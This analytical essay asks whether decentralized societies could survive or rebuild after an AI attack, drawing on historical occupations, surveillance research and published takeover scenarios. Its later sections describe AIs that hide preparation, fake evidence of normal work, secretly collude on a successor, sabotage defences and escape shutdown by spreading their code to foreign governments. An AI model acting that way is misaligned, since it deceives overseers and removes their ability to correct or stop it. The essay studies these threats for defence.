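Recovery times can also add up, because the layers depend on each other. Rebuilding a chip factory requires a reliable electricity supply, and training its engineers requires enough food for people to spend years studying. If an attack destroyed all five layers except for a few surviving communities, each recovery would have to wait for the one before.

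### Whether survivors could rebuild civilization

Joseph Tainter, an anthropologist who studies past collapses, defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity (Roman, *Theories and Models*). By this definition, a society can collapse without anybody dying. People disagree about whether the survivors of a global collapse would ever rebuild an industrial civilization.

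In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined hypothetical catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of the world's population, and judged extinction unlikely in each case. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 people, who would inherit the stored food, tools and fuel of eight billion. Many would already know how to farm, and others would have time to learn before the supplies ran out. The philosopher William MacAskill is also fairly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), partly because survivors would have libraries and could take apart the machines that earlier generations had to invent.

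The researcher Luke Kemp is more pessimistic. In a 2019 BBC article, he compared civilization to a badly built ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb it. After a short fall, ancient farmers could return to a way of life they still remembered, but few people in a modern city know how to grow their own food. Much of the easily reached coal and oil is also gone. Lewis Dartnell, who has written a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks survivors might manage with charcoal, water power and wind, but would find it much harder to industrialize than the first time. Ruined cities would, however, contain enormous amounts of refined metal, which is easier to melt down than ore is to mine.

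Small populations may also lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and over time its few thousand inhabitants stopped making bone tools and catching fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a small group has too few experts for learners to copy, so difficult skills gradually decline. Other anthropologists dispute this and suggest the Tasmanians had less use for those skills. If Henrich is right, 800,000 people in scattered groups might lose much of modern knowledge even if every library survived.

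The optimists' case is strongest for survival and farming. People in several parts of the world began farming independently, so it seems likely that survivors who already had modern crops could do it again. But industrialization happened independently only once, in Britain, and one case isn't enough to tell whether it was likely or a matter of luck.

Most of this disagreement is about what counts as recovery. Rodriguez asked whether humanity would die out, while Kemp's ladder is about how far people would fall. Haydn Belfield's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023) likewise treats collapse, recovery and existential risk as separate subjects. Humanity would have survived in a world of a hundred million farmers who still had no electricity after a thousand years, but anyone who hoped to regain hospitals and universities would consider that a failure. None of these scenarios includes an attacker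 that is still active.

### Recoveries that had outside help

Most historical recoveries drew on places the damage had not reached. Four-fifths of Japan's cities were nearly intact in 1945, and the country could import food and machinery from the United States. Western Europe received American aid under the Marshall Plan. Aleppo's seed bank relied on stores and farms in other countries. Even the NNSA, which had lost only one material, could draw on the whole American economy.

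Outside help has also restored lost knowledge. Greek palace societies collapsed around 1200 BC, and their script, Linear B, disappeared with them. Greeks did not write again for about four centuries, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. They might eventually have invented another script on their own, but that would probably have taken longer.

The Black Death is the best counterexample. It spread through most of Europe between 1347 and 1351 and killed perhaps a third to a half of the population. Few neighbouring regions could have helped, since the plague had also struck the Middle East and North Africa. Towns, churches and governments nevertheless kept working, and the survivors were often better off because labour had become scarce. The plague left fields, buildings and tools untouched, and it left some people alive in nearly every trade. Even so, England's population did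 not recover until the seventeenth century.

The Black Death suggests that a society can recover from enormous losses without help if they fall fairly evenly on every group and spare the equipment. But a deliberate attacker would probably concentrate on the people and facilities that are hardest to replace.

An attack that struck every country at once would leave none unharmed to help the others, so help would have to come from whatever the attacker had missed, such as an island or a mine. Modern trade makes this problem worse. Martin Rees writes in *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) that "a disaster in one region will cascade globally". The connections that let one country rescue another in peacetime can also cause both to fail, as when each depends on parts from the same factory.

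### What it takes to resist a modern attacker

Humanity might regenerate well as a species and as a social animal, but poorly in the capacities it needs to resist a modern attacker. The evidence mostly supports this view.

Humanity is resilient as a species because it needs so few survivors. It recovers slowly, however, so repeated attacks would still be a serious danger. Human cooperation is more resilient on both counts, since small groups can start cooperating again within hours and need hardly any equipment.

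To resist, the defenders have to cooperate, but they also have to find the attacker, communicate over long distances and keep making weapons, and these tasks depend on the layers with the fewest copies. They may also have little time. The bombing of Iran in 2026 lasted 39 days, which is less time than the emergency law allows for filling seats in the US House and a small fraction of the time it takes to build a chip factory. In a war that short, the defenders can use only what they already have, so redundancy matters more than regenerative capacity.

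People can still resist after losing their most advanced industries. Guerrillas have fought for years with rifles and home-made bombs. In 2024 Ukraine produced around two million drones, many of them in small workshops that could move if Russia found them. Such weapons would be a serious problem for an opponent that had to occupy territory with soldiers.

But those workshops get many of their motors, batteries and electronic parts from China, where the war has not damaged any factories. If the same attack had also destroyed those suppliers, Ukrainians would still have known how to assemble drones, but they could have continued only until their stocks of parts ran out.

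## Stopping regrowth without killing the population

Regrowth requires survivors, instructions, materials, time and freedom from interference. A Ukrainian workshop that runs out of motors can't build more drones, even though its workers still know how. An attacker can therefore stop a society from rebuilding by killing everyone who could rebuild it, or by leaving them alive and denying them something else they need.

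| What the attacker denies | Usual methods | How people have got around them |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Closing newspapers, cutting telephone lines, jamming radio | Couriers, illegal presses, hidden receivers |
| Assembly | Curfews, bans on meetings, informers | Meetings in homes, churches and workplaces |
| Materials | Rationing paper, fuel and parts | Theft, smuggling, home-made substitutes |
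| Time | Forced labour, arresting each new leader within weeks | Working at night, keeping deputies ready |

Killing every source of regrowth ends it permanently. Denial, the main form of suppression, requires far fewer deaths, but regrowth can resume as soon as the attacker stops. Denial also requires many people to enforce it. A common military rule of thumb is that an occupier needs 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants to keep order. Occupying the whole world would require about 166 million, several times the size of the world's armed forces combined.

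### The reply to RAND

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone and concluded that it would be very hard. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit based in Amsterdam, replied in June 2025 that they had set the bar too high. Its argument has four steps:

1. People who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the opposition, to make resistance seem pointless.
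2. This can take very few deaths. The Netherlands, with nine million people, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 in Rotterdam, or roughly 0.01% of the population.
3. An AI that had gained control could later kill everyone by any method, and take as long as it liked.
4. An attack far too small to cause extinction could therefore lead to it.

The Observatory adds that an AI might weaken resistance by manipulating what people believe, or hire helpers with stolen money.

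History supports the first step of the argument, but conquerors have usually spared people because they wanted workers and taxpayers. An AI that could run its own power stations would have less reason to spare them. The argument depends only on conquest being easier than extermination, which might still be true for such an AI.

The Rotterdam figure leaves out most of the fighting. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion that also killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers, and counting them raises the share to about 0.04%, which is still tiny. More seriously, only part of the Dutch state surrendered. The army's commander gave up after the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht too, but the queen and her ministers had already left for London, and the navy and the colonies in the East Indies fought on. Surrender also made sense because most people expected to survive it. A government that knew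 its attacker meant to kill everyone would have nothing to gain by surrendering, so an AI with that aim would have to hide it.

The third step assumes that control lasts. In the Netherlands, resistance to the German occupation grew over time. Workers in and around Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941 against the persecution of Jews, and the Germans broke the strike within days. Larger strikes followed in 1943. By 1944 about 300,000 people were in hiding, many of them fed with stolen ration cards, and that September some 30,000 railway workers stopped work until the end of the war. Even so, it took Allied armies to end the occupation. They liberated the south in late 1944 and most of the north and east in April 1945, but much of the west remained occupied until the German forces surrendered in May. An attacker that controlled every country would face no outside army.

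The fate of the Dutch Jews is the strongest evidence for the third step. Once the Germans controlled the country, they found Jews using population registers and the help of Dutch officials and police, and murdered about 102,000 out of 140,000. They could hardly have done this while the Dutch were still fighting.

The Observatory is therefore right that taking control requires much less killing than causing extinction does. Its assumption that lost control is never regained is weaker. Ireland and Algeria won independence without a foreign army defeating their rulers, although those rulers had a home to return to and could decide that staying wasn't worthwhile.

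### The attack on Poland's educated class

Poland was a harder test than the Netherlands, because the occupiers attacked its means of producing new leaders. Foreign empires had ruled the country from 1795 to 1918, and educated Poles had kept the idea of a Polish state alive throughout. The German leadership expected them to do so again. Before Germany invaded in September 1939, its police listed more than 61,000 prominent Poles, and during 1939 and 1940 they killed close to 100,000 people, including teachers, priests, doctors and officials. The Soviet Union, which occupied the east, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940. Many were reserve officers who had been doctors, lawyers or teachers in civilian life.

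The Germans also closed the schools that could have trained replacements. Redzik's *Polish Universities During the Second World War* quotes a policy document of November 1939 that called for shutting every university and secondary school because they cultivated Polish nationalism. Poles could learn to read, write and do arithmetic, but not study history or geography. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, thought Poles did not even need to learn to read.

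In Kraków the Gestapo invited academics to a lecture on 6 November 1939 and arrested them in the hall. It imprisoned 183, of whom 19 died, but protests from abroad led to the release of most of the others. Hans Frank, the governor of occupied central Poland, complained about the trouble this had caused and told his officials to send nobody else to concentration camps, but to kill such people on the spot or punish them under the law. In Lwów (now Lviv) in July 1941, SS men working from a list arrested 40 people, including 23 professors, in four hours and shot them before morning.

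### Secret schools and an underground state

Members of the pre-war teachers' union founded the Secret Teaching Organization in October 1939, within weeks of the defeat. By 1940 Poles were teaching in secret at every level. Redzik gives these figures:

| Level | Secret students |
|---|---|
| Primary | About 1.5 million |
| Secondary | About 100,000 in 1944 |
| University | About 6,300, or 13% of pre-war enrolment |

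Many of the primary pupils probably attended legal schools too and learned only the banned subjects in secret. University classes met in professors' homes, law offices and church buildings. In Lwów, teachers divided the 18 philosophy students into three groups of six.

The secret universities also replaced their leaders. When the Germans arrested the dean of Warsaw's law department in May 1941, a colleague took over, and by 1944 the department had 28 professors and 580 students. In Lwów, the SS shot the rector, and his predecessor returned to replace him.

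The schools were part of a larger underground state that answered to the Polish government in exile in London. The underground state had its own courts and education department, and its Home Army had more than 300,000 members by 1944. The Germans captured the state's civilian head in February 1943 and the Home Army's commander that June, but successors soon replaced both.

Secret teaching was dangerous and slow. About 8,000 teachers died during the war. Redzik's estimates for six secret universities add up to only 420 master's degrees and 28 doctorates, though other accounts give much higher numbers. Polish universities awarded 1,850 master's degrees in 1944–45 and 5,482 the following year, many of them to students who had begun their studies during the war.

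However, most of the professors survived. Redzik counts 245 deaths among 907, or 27%. The occupation of Poland is therefore better evidence about suppression than about what happens when an attacker kills nearly everyone who could teach the next generation.

The Germans came much closer to that with Poland's Jews, murdering about 90% of a community of more than three million. Jews in the ghettos had run secret schools too, but the Germans killed most of the teachers and pupils. Hundreds of Jewish communities never recovered. Most survivors emigrated, and what regrowth there was happened mainly in Israel and the United States.

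The underground state never governed an independent Poland. In August 1944 the Home Army rose against the Germans in Warsaw. The Germans crushed the uprising after two months, killed well over 100,000 civilians and destroyed most of the city. Soviet troops then drove the Germans out, and in March 1945 the Soviet police arrested the leaders of the underground. Poland still could not choose its own government, but it had regrown its educated class. Professors from Lwów helped rebuild the university in Wrocław, and others from Vilnius founded one in Toruń.

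### What the occupiers could not see

The German police never had a complete list of the people they wanted to kill. Educated Poles were a loose group who felt responsible for the nation, and some had no particular profession or position. The police lost track of some targets and misunderstood who others were. The killings also provoked resistance, and by 1941 the Germans had largely given up the systematic campaign in favour of reprisals.

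The police could not watch every home, and six students visiting a professor looked like friends making a social visit. The police depended on informers, searches and confessions, but members of a small group could betray only the people they knew.

The Germans also needed some trained Poles, so they allowed vocational schools, which teachers used as cover for more advanced teaching. *Medical Studies Under the Nazi German Occupation of Poland* describes a medical school of this kind in Warsaw that grew from 87 students to about 300. The Germans murdered its first head, and another professor replaced him. In 1941 German police inspected the school, reported that the teaching was too advanced and decided to close it. The staff immediately made plans to continue in secret.

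### Machines that can watch everyone

Phones and cameras might have exposed the philosophy students of Lwów within a month, because the same six people kept going to the same address. But software that looks for such patterns also flags card players and choirs. Suppose a city of 1.3 million has 5,000 secret students and teachers, and a system flags 95% of them along with 1% of everyone else. It flags 4,750 people correctly and about 13,000 by mistake. The occupiers of Warsaw, who seized people in the street for forced labour, might have arrested everyone it flagged. A modern AI could instead read each suspect's messages and rule out most of the people flagged by mistake.

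The best evidence on how well machine surveillance works comes from China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a government has to keep the whole population content, for instance by spending on welfare, unless it can identify its determined opponents. Then it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. China's Golden Shield project linked population records to identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés, and later to street cameras. If someone on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to submit a complaint, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them from travelling.

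About 660 counties and urban districts tried the cameras before the rest of the country, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared them with other counties before and after the trial. The pilot counties each had about 0.1 more political prisoners per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Welfare spending also grew more slowly in places that had completed an earlier phase of the project.

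By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that either the police had already arrested most of the dissidents or people had learned to hide, but cannot tell which. In the first case the opposition would have lost the people it needed to rebuild, but in the second it might have been rebuilding unseen.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether facial recognition prevents unrest. It uses the weather, which makes protests likelier on some days than others, because police buy more facial recognition after protests and simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, and about half as much effect where they had bought more AI and more cameras together. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither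 did AI bought by other parts of the government.

In the main version of the test, the result for AI alone was barely distinguishable from chance. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. A reduction of a quarter or a half is still far from preventing all unrest.

People may accept digital surveillance more readily than surveillance by informers. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that both deter political activity but that digital surveillance is less intrusive, so it can spread without much resistance. Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study of how citizens react when they learn of digital surveillance, that governments also hide much of it. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that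 the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules.

None of these studies covers an occupied population determined to resist, and they measure arrests, protests and compliance, which are easier to observe than secret classes. Even so, they make it likely that the Polish schools would have been much harder to run under modern surveillance. Whether surveillance would have stopped the schools entirely probably depends on who, or what, acted on the information. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, but the regime fell in 1989, when Moscow would not intervene and the security forces did not fire on the crowds.

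### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

An AI police force might never refuse an order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years or longer. They call this lock-in.

The institution would first store its goals digitally, with many copies and regular checks to correct errors. It would then have AI systems interpret those goals in new situations and carry them out. Finally, it would prevent the things that have ended earlier regimes:

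| Past source of change | Example | Why AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Allied armies in the Netherlands | One power could dominate the world |
| Ageing and death | Khrushchev reversing Stalin's policies | Software can be copied and does not age |
| New technology or social change | Printing spreading the Reformation | The regime could control research and education |
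| Rebellion | East Germany in 1989 | AI soldiers and police might never change sides |

The regime would rely on spare copies of its goals and on machines that could build more machines, the kinds of resilience it denied to its subjects. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability would be feasible, not that it will happen.

Cold Takes' earlier essay *Weak point in "most important century"* named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of its author's own case that this century could shape the very long-term future. The author called the previous treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. The 2022 report supplied much of that detail but could not offer evidence from experience, since no human institution has lasted even 10,000 years without changing its goals.

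To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime could also have no more than about a one in ten million chance of failing in any given year. Its copies might all share an unnoticed flaw, which comparing them would not reveal. The regime would also have to eliminate or absorb every rival first, and give its AI systems exactly the goals it wanted, which developers can't yet do reliably.

These objections are weaker over shorter periods. A regime with a one in a thousand chance of failing each year would have about a 90% chance of lasting a century, which is longer than most people live.

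### No group larger than ten

Suppose an attacker killed nobody but permanently prevented groups of more than ten people from coordinating. Families could still eat together and a professor could still teach six students, but nobody could run a hospital, hold an election or raise an army.

The attacker would have to stop groups from linking up as well as growing. If every member of a group of ten could start another group with nine new people, and they did the same, a plan would reach all 8.3 billion people after ten rounds. Poland's secret classes could each fit in a living room, but an underground department connected them, found teachers and organized examinations. A limit of ten that also covered linked groups would have prevented the university from existing, though individual classes could still have met.

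The attacker would also have to feed people. Farming and transport for billions require far more than ten people to work together, so machines would have to do most of the work. Everyone would then depend on the attacker for food, which would make the limit easier to enforce.

If the attacker lifted the limit after a week, neighbours would be working together within hours and many governments would be back within days, because the limit would only have blocked humanity's regenerative capacity. A longer limit would slowly destroy that capacity, as the people who know how to run things died without training successors. After a century, almost nobody alive would have worked in a large organization. People would still have language, some trust in one another and perhaps libraries, so they could probably learn again, but with many failures along the way.

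If the limit is never lifted, people who want a hospital or an elected government are no better off for having kept the ability to create one. Toby Ord and other philosophers who study existential risk count a permanent loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. Survival still matters a great deal to the people themselves, who can have friends, children and good conversations.

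An attacker that stops regrowth but leaves people alive runs a risk it would avoid by killing everyone, because the limit has to keep working every year. If the limit had a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, it would more likely than not fail within 700 years, and billions of people could then begin to organize.

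## Whether a fast, comprehensive AI attack would defeat decentralization

An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. The case that a misaligned AI could defeat even a highly decentralized world has four premises:

1. Decentralized societies have survived attacks because their attackers were slow, ill-informed and short of means, and eventually stopped.
2. A sufficiently capable AI would have none of these limits.
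3. Societies that rely on the same AI systems and infrastructure are less independent than they look.
4. A worldwide attack would leave no undamaged outsider to help the survivors.

If all four hold, decentralization would not save humanity. The argument works only if societies survived past attacks almost entirely because their attackers were limited. If some other strength also protected them, an AI without those limits could still fail. The argument depends less on shared systems and the lack of outside help, but both favour the attacker. Shared systems reduce the number of targets it has to hit, and survivors need longer to recover without outside help.

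### Three accounts of an AI victory

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, bases his argument on how many AI systems could be running. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities all want to overthrow humanity, and sets aside why they would. Training a model takes far more computing than running a copy of it. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train the first human-level model and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, equivalent to about 300 million copies working for a year.

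The AI copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more computers and soon number in the billions, so they could overpower humans without being smarter.

Karnofsky's AIs have a serious weakness, because most of their servers would be in a few places that people could shut down if they recognized the threat. The AIs would therefore need a headquarters safe from shutdown, perhaps on property rented by human allies, or on a company's own servers while they showed the company faked evidence of normal work. Karnofsky suggests they could also spread over several headquarters, which would make them decentralized too.

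AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing to build better AI. By the end of 2027 the leading American system could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people might still manage to unplug it. In 2028 both countries build robot factories under AI direction. The American and Chinese AIs then secretly agree on a joint successor, which both governments believe will keep the peace. In mid-2030 the successor kills most people within hours using biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

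The scenario doesn't explain how drones would find the submarines. Its dates are also less firm than they look. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, explains that 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, not its median forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more confident. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all of humanity together. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. They think it would find strategies nobody can anticipate, think thousands of times faster than people, and copy itself in minutes.

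The book's fictional AI, Sable, can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, when it finishes training. It then steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, and eventually invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and none of those events followed, so great mathematical ability doesn't by itself let an AI do those other things.

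In all three accounts the AI prepares in secret and attacks only when it is strong. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* likewise expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. MIRI also reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't act soon. That figure includes the chance that someone builds such an AI and fails to align it.

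### How much attackers' limits explain

Decentralized societies also have strengths that don't come from an attacker's weakness. Iran's provincial commands could fight without orders from Tehran, and boat crews in New York organized an evacuation within hours. But people can use such abilities only if they are alive and free to act, and so far that has depended on what their attackers missed or chose to spare.

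A society's structure still determines how thorough the attacker has to be. Suppose an attacker destroys each target with 99% probability, independently of the rest. It has a 98% chance of destroying both the headquarters and the only backup of a centralized state, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of destroying all of 1,000 self-governing villages. The attacker is equally capable in both cases, so the difference comes from how the society is structured.

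Each limit on the attacker can also protect people when the others are gone. For example, an AI with unlimited drones but old maps would repeatedly fail to hit villages missing from its maps.

Whether an AI would stop once it had enough is harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have strange goals and little use for people. The AI Futures Project's later scenario has misaligned AIs that want resources but care little about Earth. These AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they leave Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. An AI might therefore stop for the same reason a government does, but nobody can know whether it would until they learn what it wants.

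### Faster targeting, slower missiles

The 2026 war on Iran gives some idea of how much AI already speeds up an attack. The American military uses Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The coalition hit 152 targets on the first day of its 1991 campaign against Iraq. AI doesn't account for the whole increase, because American forces also had many more precision weapons than in 1991.

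The rate is still far below the 1,500 targets in an hour that General Fogleman forecast in the 1990s. Iran also kept fighting for more than five weeks and replaced its leaders.

One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). If 1% of the entries on a target list are wrong, a force makes one mistake every two days at 50 strikes a day and ten mistakes a day at 1,000. Such errors can kill people no one meant to target and leave the intended target undamaged.

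Choosing targets faster has a limited effect on the speed of the whole attack. Suppose planners need six hours to choose a target, and a crew needs another two to prepare a missile and fly it there. If AI cuts the choosing to one minute, the attack takes about two hours instead of eight, and even infinitely fast software couldn't reduce it below two. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The limit matters less for an attacker that has thousands of missiles ready to launch together, but someone has to build and position them first.

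Software attacks have the shortest delay, since one program can choose a target and strike it within seconds. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, October 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before site owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

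By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). This is mildly good news for defenders, who used AI to find the flaws and could close their sites while they installed the fixes. An attacking AI that found such flaws first would have no reason to report them. One mistake in PHP had exposed otherwise unrelated sites all over the world.

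According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the systems it assessed could not cause a loss of control. To do so, according to Axios, an AI would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to physical systems and resisting shutdown. Axios does not list greater speed. The report came out early in 2026, before that autumn's models, so it is weaker evidence about AI in December 2026 than about the systems it assessed.

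### The attacker's need for power, chips and repair

As RAND's researchers recognized, an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. Suppose it somehow kept its power supply but couldn't make new chips, and 10% of those it had left failed each year. Half of its chips would be gone in less than seven years. Such an AI might have enormous redundancy, with millions of copies in dozens of countries, but it would have no regenerative capacity.

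Advanced industry is humanity's weakest layer, but it protects humanity for now because an attack that destroyed the few makers of advanced chips or killed their engineers would cut off the attacker's own supply of chips. An AI that wanted to survive would have to spare that industry or build a replacement first.

In AI 2027, superintelligent AIs build a robot economy to replace the human one. They design robots and convert existing factories to make them, and the robots build more factories. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a robot economy could double in about a year, and faster while it can trade with people, because a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. By the end of 2028, the scenario's factories are making a million robots a month.

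Even at that pace, the AI would need years to build the roughly 166 million robot soldiers and police required to occupy the world. Starting from a million robots a month, it would take about 3.4 years if production doubled every year, or a little over two if it doubled every six months. An AI that meant to kill people instead of policing them could manage with far fewer robots, which may be why the scenario's AI can attack in mid-2030.

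Critics doubt that inventions turn into machines so quickly. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* objects to Karnofsky that research results have no economic value until someone develops them into products. Kraus makes a similar point about weapons, and thinks that self-reproducing microscopic factories could be very hard to invent, particularly for an AI only moderately smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would use simulations, learn more from existing data, and devote its first experiments to building faster laboratories. These methods could save a lot of design time but would help less with mining ore, pouring concrete and laying power lines.

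The need for human labour has also been a check on human rulers. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies all fail if enough people refuse to work for them, and that automation removes this check. An AI that depends on human technicians faces the same check until robots can do the repairs. Its dependence is more likely to postpone an attack than to prevent one, but there should be signs during the delay, since people would easily notice a country filling with factories that machines run for their own use. In AI 2027, however, people see this happening and mostly welcome it.

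### When defenders improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only the attacker grows stronger in the AI 2027 scenario. Scientists in the scenario have cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people seem no better protected against disease than they are now. Buterin thinks that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

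Buterin estimates how much such defences could slow the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut its spread fourfold, tests with immediate results might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5, which together makes a factor of 18. By the usual estimates, someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would reduce this to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. With a tenfold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, measles could still spread slowly. A disease designed as a weapon might also spread more easily than any natural one.

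Buterin is similarly optimistic about software because, if everyone has AI that finds bugs, developers can remove the serious ones before they release a program. He also thinks people could resist manipulation with help from an AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. In his view, it would be enough at first for politicians, officials and key programmers to have one.

He claims that an attack likely to fail even in part would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he doesn't expect people to win such a war cleanly. Suppose an AI expects to get 80% of what it wants by leaving people alone, all of it if an attack succeeds, and nothing if an attack fails. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. But if it expects people to shut it down next month, leaving them alone might get it only 5% of what it wants, and even a 10% chance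 of success would be reason enough to attack.

Buterin names three conditions for the defences to work:

- Local authorities, and not the attacking AI, control physical security in at least much of the world.
- The AI can't hack all their defences at once.
- The AI doesn't control public information so completely that nobody tries to prepare.

He wants secure software and personal AI because of the last two. He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy security from one company or develop it locally.

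### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but objected that the scenario has no loyal AI to do the preparing. In the same discussion, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that all the best AIs in the scenario are allied against people, so if any defence would stop the takeover, they can fail to produce it or produce a bad version.

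Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could transform the economy, asked whether they could do this unnoticed. He suggested that a company could have its AI list the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a good idea the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the omission meant, just as the public today doesn't want AI companies to gather unaccountable power but can't agree on whether any particular step is sinister. Davidson's test might work in a company where everyone was already suspicious, but in the scenario the company's leaders trust their AI.

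Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving a strike from winning the war. France might keep its electricity on during a cyberattack by a superintelligence, but it would then have to defeat robot armies built by the world's two largest economies. This is a good objection to relying on secure software alone, but not to Buterin's argument about deterrence, since an AI that would win a long war might still prefer to avoid one.

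They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo fears that a loyal AI six months behind the misaligned one would lose. Davidson thinks that delay would be fine, because the physical work for a takeover takes years. But physical work would slow the defence too. A loyal AI might design an air filter in an afternoon, but people would still have to install it in hundreds of millions of buildings. Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, added that defences rarely arrive before the harm. He wrote that chatbots had drawn some users into delusions before anyone had built an AI to talk them out of it.

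Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, which he said was simplified partly to keep the story short. Buterin is therefore probably right that a clean victory for the attacker is unlikely. But the defenders could still lose a messy war, and their chances would depend largely on whether they had an AI of nearly equal ability that was really on their side.

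### Many governments, few AI models

Countries with separate armies, grids and parliaments may all rely on the same few AI models. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Running many copies of a model does not protect against a fault in its goals, because every copy has the same fault.

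Ten different models could offer much more protection. If each had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, all ten would be misaligned about once in ten million cases. Demski doubts they would be so independent, because companies train their models with similar methods and data.

Shared systems are a danger even without a hostile AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. AI agents add connections to such systems and act faster than people can follow. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only a fifth of firms already using AI said they had mature rules for managing autonomous agents. Jackson also thinks a country that limits the damage from AI accidents may eventually overtake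 one that developed advanced AI sooner. If so, governments have a reason to keep some systems separate before anyone attacks them.

Rival AIs might also restrain one another. The AI Futures Project's later scenario explores this with three American companies only a month apart. One company's AI is loyal and helps expose another AI, called Agent-4. The loyal AI has the advantage of telling the truth about itself, and people who believe it give it more computers. Agent-4 can break laws, act without permission, and concentrate on any area where causing harm is easier than preventing it.

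After the United States shuts it down, Agent-4 publishes its own code and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen of them, afraid of depending on the Americans, start to run it on their own computers. This makes them more independent politically, but it also exposes them all to the same common-cause failure and gives Agent-4 a dispersed set of hosts that no single strike can eliminate.

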